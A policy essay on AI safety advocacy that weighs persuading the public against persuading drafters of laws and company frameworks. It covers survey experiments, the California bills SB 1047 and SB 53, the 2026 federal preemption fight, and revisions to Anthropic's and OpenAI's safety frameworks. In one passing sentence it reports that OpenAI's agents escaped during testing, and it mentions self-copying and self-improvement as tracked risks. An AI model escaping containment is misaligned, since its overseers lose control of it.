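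After 10 days, about half the effect in the public sample was gone. It was about the same size on day 30 as on day 10, though the researchers had expected it to keep shrinking. They suggest that an article brings certain considerations to mind, an effect that fades quickly, and also gives readers information, which they keep.

Two of the three authors worked at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that paid the respondents and whose scholars had written most of the articles. These ties are a reason for some caution, although Cato had agreed in advance to publication whatever the results, and the authors had registered most of their analyses beforehand. They added the agreement measure later, so the shifts on the original scales are slightly better evidence than the 20-point figure. A more basic limitation is that a month is short compared with the life of a law.

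### News coverage and advertising

Writing can also change what people talk about. For *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (2017), King, Schneer and White persuaded 33 mostly small American news outlets to publish certain stories at randomly chosen times. In each trial, two to five outlets prepared articles on one subject within a broad policy area, such as immigration or climate. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news, then randomly chose one of them for publication. They ran 35 trials between October 2014 and March 2016.

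Twitter posts about the policy area rose by 19.4% on the first day after publication. The extra posts over the whole week came to 62.7% of one normal day's volume, or about 13,000 posts. By the sixth day the effect was close to zero. Opinions in the posts shifted by 2.3 percentage points towards the position taken in the articles, but this doesn't show that individuals changed their minds, because different people may have been posting.

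This is impressive for about three small outlets at a time. But the researchers chose quiet weeks and avoided breaking news. Articles about AI in September 2026 competed with a great deal of other AI coverage, so three more might have added much less. The number of posts is also only a rough guide to salience, since someone can post about immigration without considering it one of the country's main problems.

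The effects of political advertising also fade quickly. In 2006, Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues worked with the Texas governor's campaign on about $2 million of television and radio advertising. They randomized when the television ads started in each media market and how heavily they ran, and tracked opinion throughout with telephone polls. The heaviest advertising raised support for the governor by several percentage points, but the researchers could find no effect a week later (*How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, 2011).

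An opinion piece's effect may last longer because the piece has more information in it. Readers in the experiment by Coppock and colleagues spent two to four minutes on a factual argument, while a typical campaign advertisement lasts 30 seconds and contains little that voters don't already know. The governor's opponents were also campaigning, whereas nobody sent the op-ed readers a rebuttal. Competition, rather than the form of the message, could therefore explain part of the difference in how long the effects lasted.

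None of these experiments concerned AI, but Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three that did, with 10,800 participants in total. People read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms, or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks without making them less concerned about immediate harms. In every case, people worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophic risks. This answers the common objection that writing about extreme risks draws concern away from problems such as discrimination or job losses. But headlines contain much less argument than an essay, and the experiments measured immediate reactions, so they can't show whether a reader would still be more worried three months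 later, when a legislature might be voting.

### The arithmetic of half-life

If an effect fades at a constant rate, the share that remains after *t* days is

share remaining = 0.5^(*t* / half-life)

After 90 days, 12.5% of the effect remains if its half-life is 30 days, and about 84% remains if its half-life is one year.

| Half-life | Left after 10 days | Left after 30 days | Left after 90 days | Left after one year |
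|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 10% | 0.1% | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| 30 days | 79% | 50% | 12.5% | 0.02% |
| One year | 98% | 94% | 84% | 50% |

The op-ed results don't fit any single row. A half-life of 10 days would explain the loss of half the effect by day 10, but it would leave only one eighth on day 30, when the researchers still found about half. It makes more sense to treat the effect as two parts, one that disappears within days and another that lasts much longer.

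Nobody knows the half-life of the longer-lasting part. If it were 30 days, over a third of that part should have disappeared between day 10 and day 30, which doesn't match the flat results. If it were a year, only about 4% should have disappeared, too little for the experiment to detect. A half-life of six months would have been almost as hard to distinguish from no decay. The difference between six months and a year matters a lot over longer periods. If an article raises agreement by 20 points and 10 of them remain on day 10, about five points would remain a year after that with a one-year half-life, and about 2.5 with a six-month half-life.

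The half-life of an essay's effect also determines how much separate essays can build on each other. If a writer publishes a similar essay every 30 days for the same readers, and the effects have a 30-day half-life and simply add up, the total never exceeds twice the effect of one essay. With a one-year half-life, 12 essays would add up to about nine times the effect of one. Real readers wouldn't move that far, since the second essay can't persuade people the first has already convinced. Still, steady writing builds up much more if it leaves people with information they remember.

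### From assigned readers to a published essay

An article has a larger effect on people when researchers assign them to read it than it does after ordinary publication. Experimenters pay people to read something they might never have chosen. On a newspaper's website, people skip headlines that bore them or that they expect to disagree with, and they may see a reply on the same page. Coppock and colleagues say their estimates may be an upper bound for these reasons.

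They estimate that an opinion piece in a major newspaper has about 400,000 readers, roughly 0.2% of American adults, so if one in ten of those readers changed their minds, national opinion would move by 0.02 percentage points. They also estimate a cost of 50 cents to $3 per mind changed. This is cheap, but it depends on a readership that most writers on AI safety don't have.

A more typical essay might appear in a newsletter, where 50,000 people open it and 20,000 finish it. Of those who finish, 14,000 already agreed with the writer, which leaves 6,000 to persuade. In the experiment, agreement rose from 50% to 70%, so about 40% of the people who would otherwise have disagreed came to agree. At that rate, the essay would persuade 2,400 people, and about 1,200 of them would still agree after 10 days. The 20-point effect on assigned readers becomes a lasting effect of 2.4 points among the people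 who opened the essay, before counting any opposing arguments they meet.

Nationally, 1,200 people are about one adult in 220,000. The 14-point increase in the share who put AI among their top issues represents roughly 37 million adults. No single essay could have contributed noticeably to that, and a writer whose subject rises in the polls after she publishes has almost no evidence that she caused it.

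Field experiments, which try to measure effects under ordinary conditions, have found less evidence of persuasion than the survey experiments. In one that Coppock and colleagues review, researchers randomly sent people in Virginia the *Washington Post*, the more conservative *Washington Times*, or neither. They found little difference in political knowledge or opinions about events, though both newspapers increased support for the Democratic candidate for governor. In another, researchers tested newspaper stories both in a laboratory and in the field. The stories had large effects on some attitudes in the laboratory, but in the field only one of 17 attitude measures showed a significant effect. Many participants may not have read the papers they received, so the studies could have missed modest effects. The same problem could limit an essay's influence, because people who receive it may not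 read it either.

But counting only direct readers can underestimate an essay's influence. A journalist may repeat its argument to a much larger audience, or a teacher may assign it for years. Survey experiments measure neither effect. The news experiment comes closer because it counted posts across the country, including those by people who may never have visited the outlets' websites. To raise attention to AI in a particular week, a writer would probably do better to get two or three outlets to cover the same subject than to publish one more essay alone, though that experiment suggests most of the extra discussion would be over within a week.

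## Does public attention decide what the drafters can do?

Drafters usually work for someone who answers to voters, customers or shareholders, so public attention may limit what they can write. This makes it harder for a writer to divide effort between drafters and the public, because persuading one group may depend on persuading the other. A good memo could fail because nobody except the drafters was asking for its main clause. An essay could help get that clause adopted, even if no drafter reads it, by making the clause safer for a politician to support.

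### Quiet and noisy politics

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper examined this problem in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011). He mainly studied the rules in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan on hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against the wishes of its managers. Many people can lose their jobs in a takeover, but few voters follow the rules and parties rarely campaign on them. Culpepper argues that organised managers therefore largely got the rules they wanted, whichever party was in government.

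Culpepper attributes managers' success more to expertise than to campaign donations. Legislators knew little about takeovers and deferred to managers, who also sat on the working groups that drafted rules and gave journalists their view of the issue. These advantages shrink when many voters are watching, because a politician who defers to business can then lose votes for it. Executive pay angers voters, and Culpepper found that managers had more trouble getting their way on it.

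His account also depends on whether the rules are laws or informal arrangements.

| | Few voters are watching | Many voters are watching |
|---|---|---|
| Informal rules | Firms largely govern themselves | Organised interests, such as employers and unions, bargain |
| Formal laws | Officials settle the details with firms and experts | Parties compete over the issue |

Company safety frameworks began as informal rules that few voters were watching, which helps explain how METR could influence Anthropic's first one through private conversations. But METR had rare expertise and was proposing something companies could accept. When companies dislike a clause, a writer who argues for it in private is competing with people who know the technology better and may see the drafters every week.

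The theory is harder to apply to AI because AI companies disagree in public about regulation, whereas managers mostly agreed with each other about takeovers. It's often unclear what would count as a victory for business. Culpepper measured how noisy an issue was by counting newspaper articles, so that he wouldn't call an issue noisy just because business had lost. For AI, the share of Americans who put it among their top five issues can serve as the measure.

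### Does policy follow public opinion?

If politicians answer to voters mainly when voters are paying attention, policy should follow opinion more closely on salient issues. Paul Burstein's *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy* (2003) reviewed 30 studies and found that opinion affected policy in about three quarters of the cases researchers had measured, with a stronger effect on salient issues. That share is probably too high for policy in general, because researchers need polls to measure the effect, and pollsters mostly ask about subjects that people already care about.

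Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page reached a much bleaker conclusion in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They collected 1,779 poll questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed changes to national policy, and recorded whether the government made each change within four years. They then put the views of middle-income people, people near the top of the income scale, and major interest groups into one model. In that model, the views of middle-income people had almost no effect on policy, while those of the other two groups had a substantial effect.

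Critics found problems with this result. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) showed that middle-income and affluent majorities agreed on about nine in ten of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way only 53% of the time. Bashir (2015) added that the model explained little of the variation in outcomes, and that its method could miss real influence by the middle because the two groups' views were so similar. Gilens and Page reply that people who win only because the affluent agree with them have no influence of their own. That is a good point about political equality, but it matters less to a writer whose proposal is popular with both groups.

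Their data also show that popular proposals often fail, which the critics don't dispute. Even when about 80% of the public favoured a change, the government made it only about 43% of the time. So the fact that two thirds of Americans want more AI regulation doesn't guarantee a law. They also haven't said which law they want, and almost any bill could fit the description "more regulation".

### Two California bills

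State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The bill would have required developers to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. The state could have sued a developer whose model caused one.

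The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found that support for SB 1047 among Californians rose from 59% in July 2024 to 70% in late August. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, described it much less favourably and found only 28% in favour. Most respondents had probably heard little about the bill and were reacting to the pollster's description.

The legislature passed the bill by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could miss dangerous smaller ones and give the public a false sense of security. OpenAI, Meta and several Democratic members of Congress had opposed the bill, while Elon Musk and many Hollywood actors had supported it. People with a stake in AI argued hard over the bill, but there was little sign that ordinary voters would punish Newsom for either decision. This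 is close to what Culpepper's theory predicts. Voters favoured the bill but few cared much about it, so their support helped legislators to vote for it but didn't make a veto politically risky.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, began in January 2025 with protections for whistleblowers and a plan for public computing. In July, a few weeks after Newsom's experts published their final report, Wiener added requirements for companies to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto.

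SB 53 has no general duty of reasonable care and no shutdown requirement, and it caps penalties at $1 million per violation. The July version would have required outside audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passage, even though the expert report had described independent assessment favorably. Anthropic endorsed the bill that September.

Public opinion doesn't seem to have determined the direction, because Californians had apparently liked the stricter bill too. The experts gave Newsom a justification for signing something, and companies' objections probably limited what it could require. Public opinion may have helped create the opportunity, since a governor who has vetoed a popular bill has a reason to show that he takes the subject seriously. The failed bill probably helped too, because without it Newsom would have had less reason to ask for the report.

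### The Senate's 99 to 1 vote

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters of the clause argued that companies couldn't comply with 50 different sets of rules. The Senate removed the clause on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

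Few voters were paying attention to the clause, though the margin suggests a public uproar. Five months later, only 7% of Americans put AI among their top five issues. The opposition came mostly from organised groups, including state attorneys general, Republican governors, child safety campaigners and musicians. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had passed a law against AI imitations of singers, negotiated a weaker version with the clause's main sponsor, Ted Cruz, and then abandoned the deal. After that the clause was certain to lose, and even Cruz voted to remove it, so the margin exaggerates how strongly senators felt.

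In this case, public opinion at most helped to stop a reversal. Stopping the clause was easier than writing a federal law would have been, because the clause's opponents didn't have to agree on anything else. A campaigner worried about children's use of chatbots and a researcher worried about bioweapons could both want states to keep their powers.

The vote also didn't end the attempt. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill on frontier AI. A House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*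 (2026). The bill's Republican author, Doug Fiefia, then unseated a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. Republican voters evidently didn't reject him for opposing the White House on AI, though they may have chosen him for other reasons.

### The federal contest of 2026

By mid-2026 the main federal question was what should replace state laws. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint published on 2 June, proposed "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write the rules shared by California, New York and Illinois into federal law and then override state laws on the same risks. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would evaluate the most capable models before release. It could recommend safeguards but couldn't block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline.

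Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, argues that inconsistent state requirements are hardest on small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That is a reasonable argument for a single set of rules, but the order in which parts of the law take effect matters a lot. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a clause-by-clause critique, points out that Congress could override state laws immediately, while there are no accepted methods yet for measuring loss of control, and certified assessors would take years to establish. Until then the country could have neither working state rules nor working federal ones. A poll about whether people want more regulation doesn't measure what they think of this problem. Even when a debate gets a lot of public attention, some parts of it can get very little, and those parts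 may determine whether the law works.

Two days after the blueprint, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that it would have overridden state AI laws for three years. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the 269-page draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). A letter against the three-year override was signed by 203 state lawmakers from 42 states.

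Seven weeks later the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in only three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says this answered the main objection of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that now supports the bill. Nat Purser, of a research institute that promotes AI audits, credited "substantial engagement and feedback" for the improvement, in a statement collected by Capitol Releases. The sponsors had reason to publicise praise, so these statements don't show which group persuaded them. Still, the sponsors changed an important clause in response to organised criticism before AI became a priority for many voters. News that OpenAI's agents had escaped during testing came out the same week the bill was introduced, and one sponsor cited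 it, but the sponsors had almost certainly written most of the bill by then.

The bill also departed from OpenAI's blueprint, so the company's early and detailed proposal didn't determine what the drafters wrote. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after a new finding of danger.

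Other wording was weaker. The bill defines acceptable safeguards as those that leave a model's expected benefits greater than its catastrophic risk, so a developer with a high enough estimate of the benefits could justify a lot of danger. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* also objected that whistleblowers had no way to report violations. Few voters will ever hear about either problem, but a well-informed writer could raise both with a drafter.

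Attention rose quickly after July. On 9 September Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, declared the policy window "open, for now". In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane asked Congress to pass mandatory safety rules before it adjourned and endorsed four more California bills, some of which OpenAI had previously declined to endorse. Lehane attributed the change to a recent jump in AI capabilities. Public pressure is another plausible explanation, and the timing is consistent with both. Meanwhile, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was helping to fund Leading the Future, a campaign group that wants light regulation, so the essay gives an incomplete picture of the political activity of OpenAI's leaders.

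At the end of September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of six technology companies. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that the accord focused on voluntary measures, such as having auditors inside and outside a company assess safety. Public concern probably helped bring about the accord, but the president and the companies seem to have chosen its terms. Because the agreement was informal, Trump could respond to that concern without imposing duties he opposed.

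### What the November elections changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Many of the winners took the result as a mandate to regulate AI. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, describe Democrats who beat Republican incumbents in Texas and Ohio partly by campaigning on unease about data centres, which Chow (2026) also emphasises in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*. But a voter angry about a data centre near her home may care about electricity bills and have no opinion on how a developer should test its models.

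The campaign groups' results are hard to interpret. Public First, which supports stricter regulation and has funding from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 congressional candidates (59%) won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 (85%) won. But NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* explains that many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats and would have won anyway.

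The elections did change who will write the laws, and voters can do this without ever reading a bill. Wiener, who wrote both California bills, is joining the House, as is Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's, lost his primary in June after Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him.

On 19 November Trahan changed the clause on state laws again, so that her outline would override only state laws that protect people less than the federal law does. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to the changes. According to the same report, her new version would also require disclosures and audits about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. In July she had needed a deal with a Republican,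 but from January her party will control the House. This is the clearest case in 2026 of voters changing what a drafter could propose, but they did it by changing the majority in a national election, where they were also voting on prices, jobs and other issues.

Amodei moved in the same direction. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had accepted that federal law should override state rules on the specific safety functions it covered. On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for a federal law:

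- developers must assess the risks of their models
- they must test the models and submit to audits
- independent evaluators work inside the companies
- speed limits prevent full recursive self-improvement
- government and industry control the overall pace of frontier AI

He argued that federal law should mainly set a minimum, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that complying with AI laws shouldn't protect a company from being sued for negligence. He rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Mowshowitz agrees with him on state laws and liability but doubts that risk reports and audits would have enough force. He points out that Anthropic has a main policy and wrote a separate framework to comply with SB 53, so a company can satisfy a legal requirement with one document and make its real decisions under another.

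| Date in 2026 | Proposal | What happens to state laws on frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | OpenAI's blueprint | Congress overrides those on the same risks |
| 4 June | Great American AI Act draft | Congress overrides them for three years |
| June | Anthropic's framework | Congress overrides them only on the safety functions it regulates |
| 23 July | FRONTIER Act | States can't add duties on risk transparency, audits or incident reporting |
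| 19 November | Trahan's revision | Stronger state laws survive |
| 30 November | Amodei's principles | States can go further in most areas |

By 4 December Congress hadn't passed any of this. AP found no clear consensus on which ideas a final law should contain, whether it should override state laws, or whether the Senate should create a new AI committee. Some incoming House committee leaders were already lobbying against a special AI panel because they wanted to protect their own jurisdiction. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. The FRONTIER Act will expire when the current Congress ends in January unless it passes first, so Trahan will probably have to reintroduce it.

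Even then, Democrats will need Republican help. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, four more than Democrats will have. If Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him would take 67 votes in the Senate and the support of about 30 Republicans in the House. Public attention could matter most with those Republicans, but only if it made them fear their voters more than the president.

### Writing for drafters or for the public

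Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, makes a good case against going to the public too soon. He argues that safety advocates used the attention that followed ChatGPT to demand binding rules before the harms were visible. Voters and companies would have felt the costs immediately, while the benefits lay in the future. Some warnings, especially about biological weapons, then looked exaggerated when early evidence showed limited risk. Through the fight over SB 1047, opponents also got to know each other and practised their arguments. Leicht would have put more effort into government AI safety institutes, which attracted little opposition and could advise politicians when there was next a chance to pass rules.

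Events since then have partly supported Leicht. Opponents of regulation did return with more money, and the successor to the US AI Safety Institute survived a change of government and became central to OpenAI's blueprint. But SB 53 passed a year after SB 1047 failed, so the early fight didn't prevent a milder law and may have made one easier to pass. Leicht also accepts that his argument is weaker if AI could become very dangerous without smaller accidents first.

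The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has that worry. It spent two decades on technical research, concluded that the research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and announced in January 2024 that it would put policy and public communication first. Its goal is a worldwide halt to frontier AI development. In 2025 its leaders Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI could hardly pursue a halt through a company's drafters, because they have no authority to grant one.

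PauseAI, founded in 2023, organises protests and volunteers to demand an international pause. Its supporters argue that politicians won't take on the industry until enough voters insist. A writer can address both the public and the people who draft laws. ControlAI, a campaign group based in Britain, campaigns publicly and briefs legislators directly, and by December 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful systems.

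Supporters of public campaigns reply to the insiders, with good reason, that private persuasion mostly wins what powerful people are already willing to give. Drafters dropped SB 1047's duty of care, and companies weakened the pause in METR's original proposal. An insider who depends on access may also stop asking for things that would make her lose it.

Insiders can answer that public pressure is hard to direct at a particular result. The accord shows how a president can satisfy a demand for action with a voluntary agreement, and concern about AI can end up producing rules on data centres. AP reports that a new group called Irreplaceable is modelling a seven-figure campaign to halt frontier AI on the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s. The freeze was very popular, and the House passed a resolution supporting it in 1983, but the resolution wasn't binding and no freeze followed. Campaigners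 can fairly reply that the movement helped to push President Reagan towards arms negotiations, a large achievement even though the movement had asked for something else.

The two groups also disagree about whether radical demands help moderates. In 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested a version of this question in experiments on the animal rights and climate movements. Support for a moderate group rose when people read about another group that used radical tactics, but radical demands alone didn't have this effect. MIRI makes a radical demand through books and interviews, so the study gives little reason to expect that its campaign will make a moderate bill more popular. The campaign may still help by persuading people that the danger is real.

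Much of the disagreement comes from different views of what would make AI acceptably safe. Someone who thinks audits and incident reports would be enough can find drafters working on those clauses now, and some of these drafters have changed their text after criticism. A worldwide halt would need far more political support than any drafter can provide, so someone who thinks nothing less would work has good reason to try to persuade the public, despite the worse odds.

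## How long do changes to a document last?

A common objection to lobbying companies about their documents is that changes that are easy to make are also easy to reverse. A writer might persuade a safety team to add a clause in one afternoon, and the company might remove it at the next revision without telling her that a revision was under way. The first safety frameworks are now about three years old, which is long enough to check how often this happens.

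### Anthropic's pledge to hold back

Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. The main promise stayed in the first four versions. The May 2025 version (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

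Anthropic weakened some smaller promises sooner. In October 2024 it doubled the maximum time between rounds of testing from three months to six. It admitted that its latest tests had finished three days late, and argued that the shorter cycle led to rushed work. In the same revision, it decided that a model's ability to copy itself and survive would prompt more tests but no longer automatically trigger stricter safeguards. It also made the policy stricter in one respect, by adding a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research.

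In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. On 14 May it narrowed the security standard for the third level, so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Eight days later it applied third-level protections for the first time. Anthropic said the main danger was large numbers of users getting around a released model's safeguards, and that a few employees capable of theft added little to it. That is plausible, but when a company relaxes a standard just before having to meet it, outsiders can't easily tell whether it did so because the standard was wrong or because it was inconvenient.

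Anthropic dropped the main promise on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and most of the demanding safeguards are in the second list. An executive said unilateral commitments made no sense while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

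The 8 July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the fuller argument. If one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic added that this situation hadn't arisen yet, which means it gave up the pledge before the pledge had required it to pause.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But he accepted that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself. On LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, a commenter on the same post quoted an earlier description of such commitments, which promised delay "if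 needed". The commenter thought it odd to read this as a promise to delay only if everyone else did. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments.

Karnofsky is right about the formal position, and some readers had noticed it. A critic in the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* had warned that the policy didn't strictly require a pause and that Anthropic probably wouldn't pause. But competition was the most predictable reason to want to drop the pledge, and METR's 2023 proposal included an exception for it. A promise to pause that lapses when rivals keep going is worth much less than most readers thought this pledge was.

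### What replaced the pledge

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, one that passes its threshold for automating AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that the risk is contained, and it must then match their safeguards. A single careless competitor at the frontier rules out both situations. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but doesn't promise to.

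One way to meet the threshold is for AI to double the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In July 2026 Anthropic narrowed this test, so that AI tools wouldn't meet it merely by keeping progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. On 9 November the company said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. But *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the next day Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

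Under the old pledge, a model that passed a threshold needed matching safeguards before Anthropic could train or deploy it. Less than nine months after dropping the pledge, the company announced that it had met this threshold. The old and new definitions differ, so nobody can say exactly what the old policy would have required that month. Still, the pledge was in force for almost two and a half years while it was relatively easy to keep, and Anthropic had dropped it by the time it might have become burdensome.

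Anthropic slowed down in November even though no clause clearly required it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Amodei announced a 14-day wait, although he recommended 60 to 90 days. Amodei says he hopes to formalise the company's voluntary steps over time. Until then, Anthropic can end them without amending any document.

Anthropic has also kept some of its softer promises. Version 3.0 introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that Anthropic says aren't hard commitments. One goal was to get better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. A modest goal that staff are already working towards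 may do more than a strict rule that leaders drop under pressure. However, the company chooses these goals itself, which makes them easier to meet.

### OpenAI's second version

OpenAI replaced its 2023 Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025.

| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | One of four tracked areas | Outside the framework |
| Nuclear and radiological threats | Tracked with biological and chemical ones | An area for research |
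| Autonomy | Tracked as one area | AI self-improvement tracked, other abilities left for research |
| Deployment | Only models at medium or below after safeguards | High-capability models too, if safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk |
| Further development | Only models at high or below after safeguards | Halt at the critical level until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| A rival's unsafe release | No stated exception | OpenAI may adjust its requirements |

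In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would now track only risks that were plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Persuasion may have failed the last test, because propaganda usually does its damage slowly. OpenAI promised to deal with persuasion in other ways, such as its Model Spec, limits on political campaigning and investigations into misuse. These measures mostly govern how people use a model after release, and they don't set a level of persuasive ability at which OpenAI would have to hold a model back.

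The exception for rivals has four conditions. OpenAI would first confirm that another developer had released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would also announce the adjustment publicly, check that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions are stricter than a simple right to match competitors, and the public announcement would give critics something to object to, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the conditions.

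Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, noticed another change, which the company had left off its list. OpenAI no longer required safety tests on fine-tuned versions of its models, meaning versions with extra training for a particular purpose. A writer who checks only a company's own summary could miss the loss of a clause she cared about.

The rule requiring a halt at the critical level lasted better. OpenAI kept a version of it in 2025, and it was still in place when the company slowed its work on Astra in 2026. But the rule is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI writes the safeguards that end the halt.

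Provisions also spread between companies. OpenAI acknowledged that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel ones that Anthropic introduced in 2024. Anthropic has since replaced its own with broader Risk Reports, but OpenAI kept the earlier format.

### Europe's postponed duties

Laws are harder to change, but legislators can delay a duty before anyone has to obey it. The EU's AI Act was due to apply its main rules for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days before that date and delayed the rules to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It also delayed the rules for AI built into products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028.

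The European Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025, arguing that the technical standards companies needed weren't ready. The standards were indeed unfinished, and complying without them would have been hard. Civil society groups replied that people would go without protection for longer, and that companies had learned they could win a delay by waiting and complaining. The postponed duties are still law, so the delay is less serious than a repeal, but it gives opponents another 16 months to seek further changes.

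Other parts of the Act have lasted. Its bans on a few uses of AI have applied since February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. Legislators also strengthened the Act when they reopened it through the Omnibus, adding bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

The EU's procedure made the change slower and more visible than the one at Anthropic. The Commission, the Parliament and the member states spent eight months on the Omnibus, and opponents knew about it throughout. Anthropic needed only to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust and get its own board's approval, and most outsiders learned of version 3.0 on the day it took effect.

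### Why some reforms survive

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik followed several major American reforms after Congress passed them. He found that passing a reform often settled less than its supporters expected. Some reforms lasted because they changed who had an interest in the policy.

The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many tax breaks and lowered rates. The benefits were spread across millions of taxpayers, few of whom organised to defend the new system, while industries still wanted their own exceptions. Over the following years, Congress raised rates and restored some of the breaks.

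Airline deregulation lasted much better. In 1978 Congress began to end federal control of fares and routes, and it later abolished the agency responsible. Airlines reorganised their networks around hub airports, and new companies entered the market. Some of the older airlines that might have campaigned to bring back the rules went bankrupt. Restoring the old system would have meant rebuilding an agency and undoing investments that companies had made.

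Patashnik's account suggests three questions about a clause. Does an organised group benefit from it? Have people spent money or changed their work because of it? How hard or expensive would it be to reverse?

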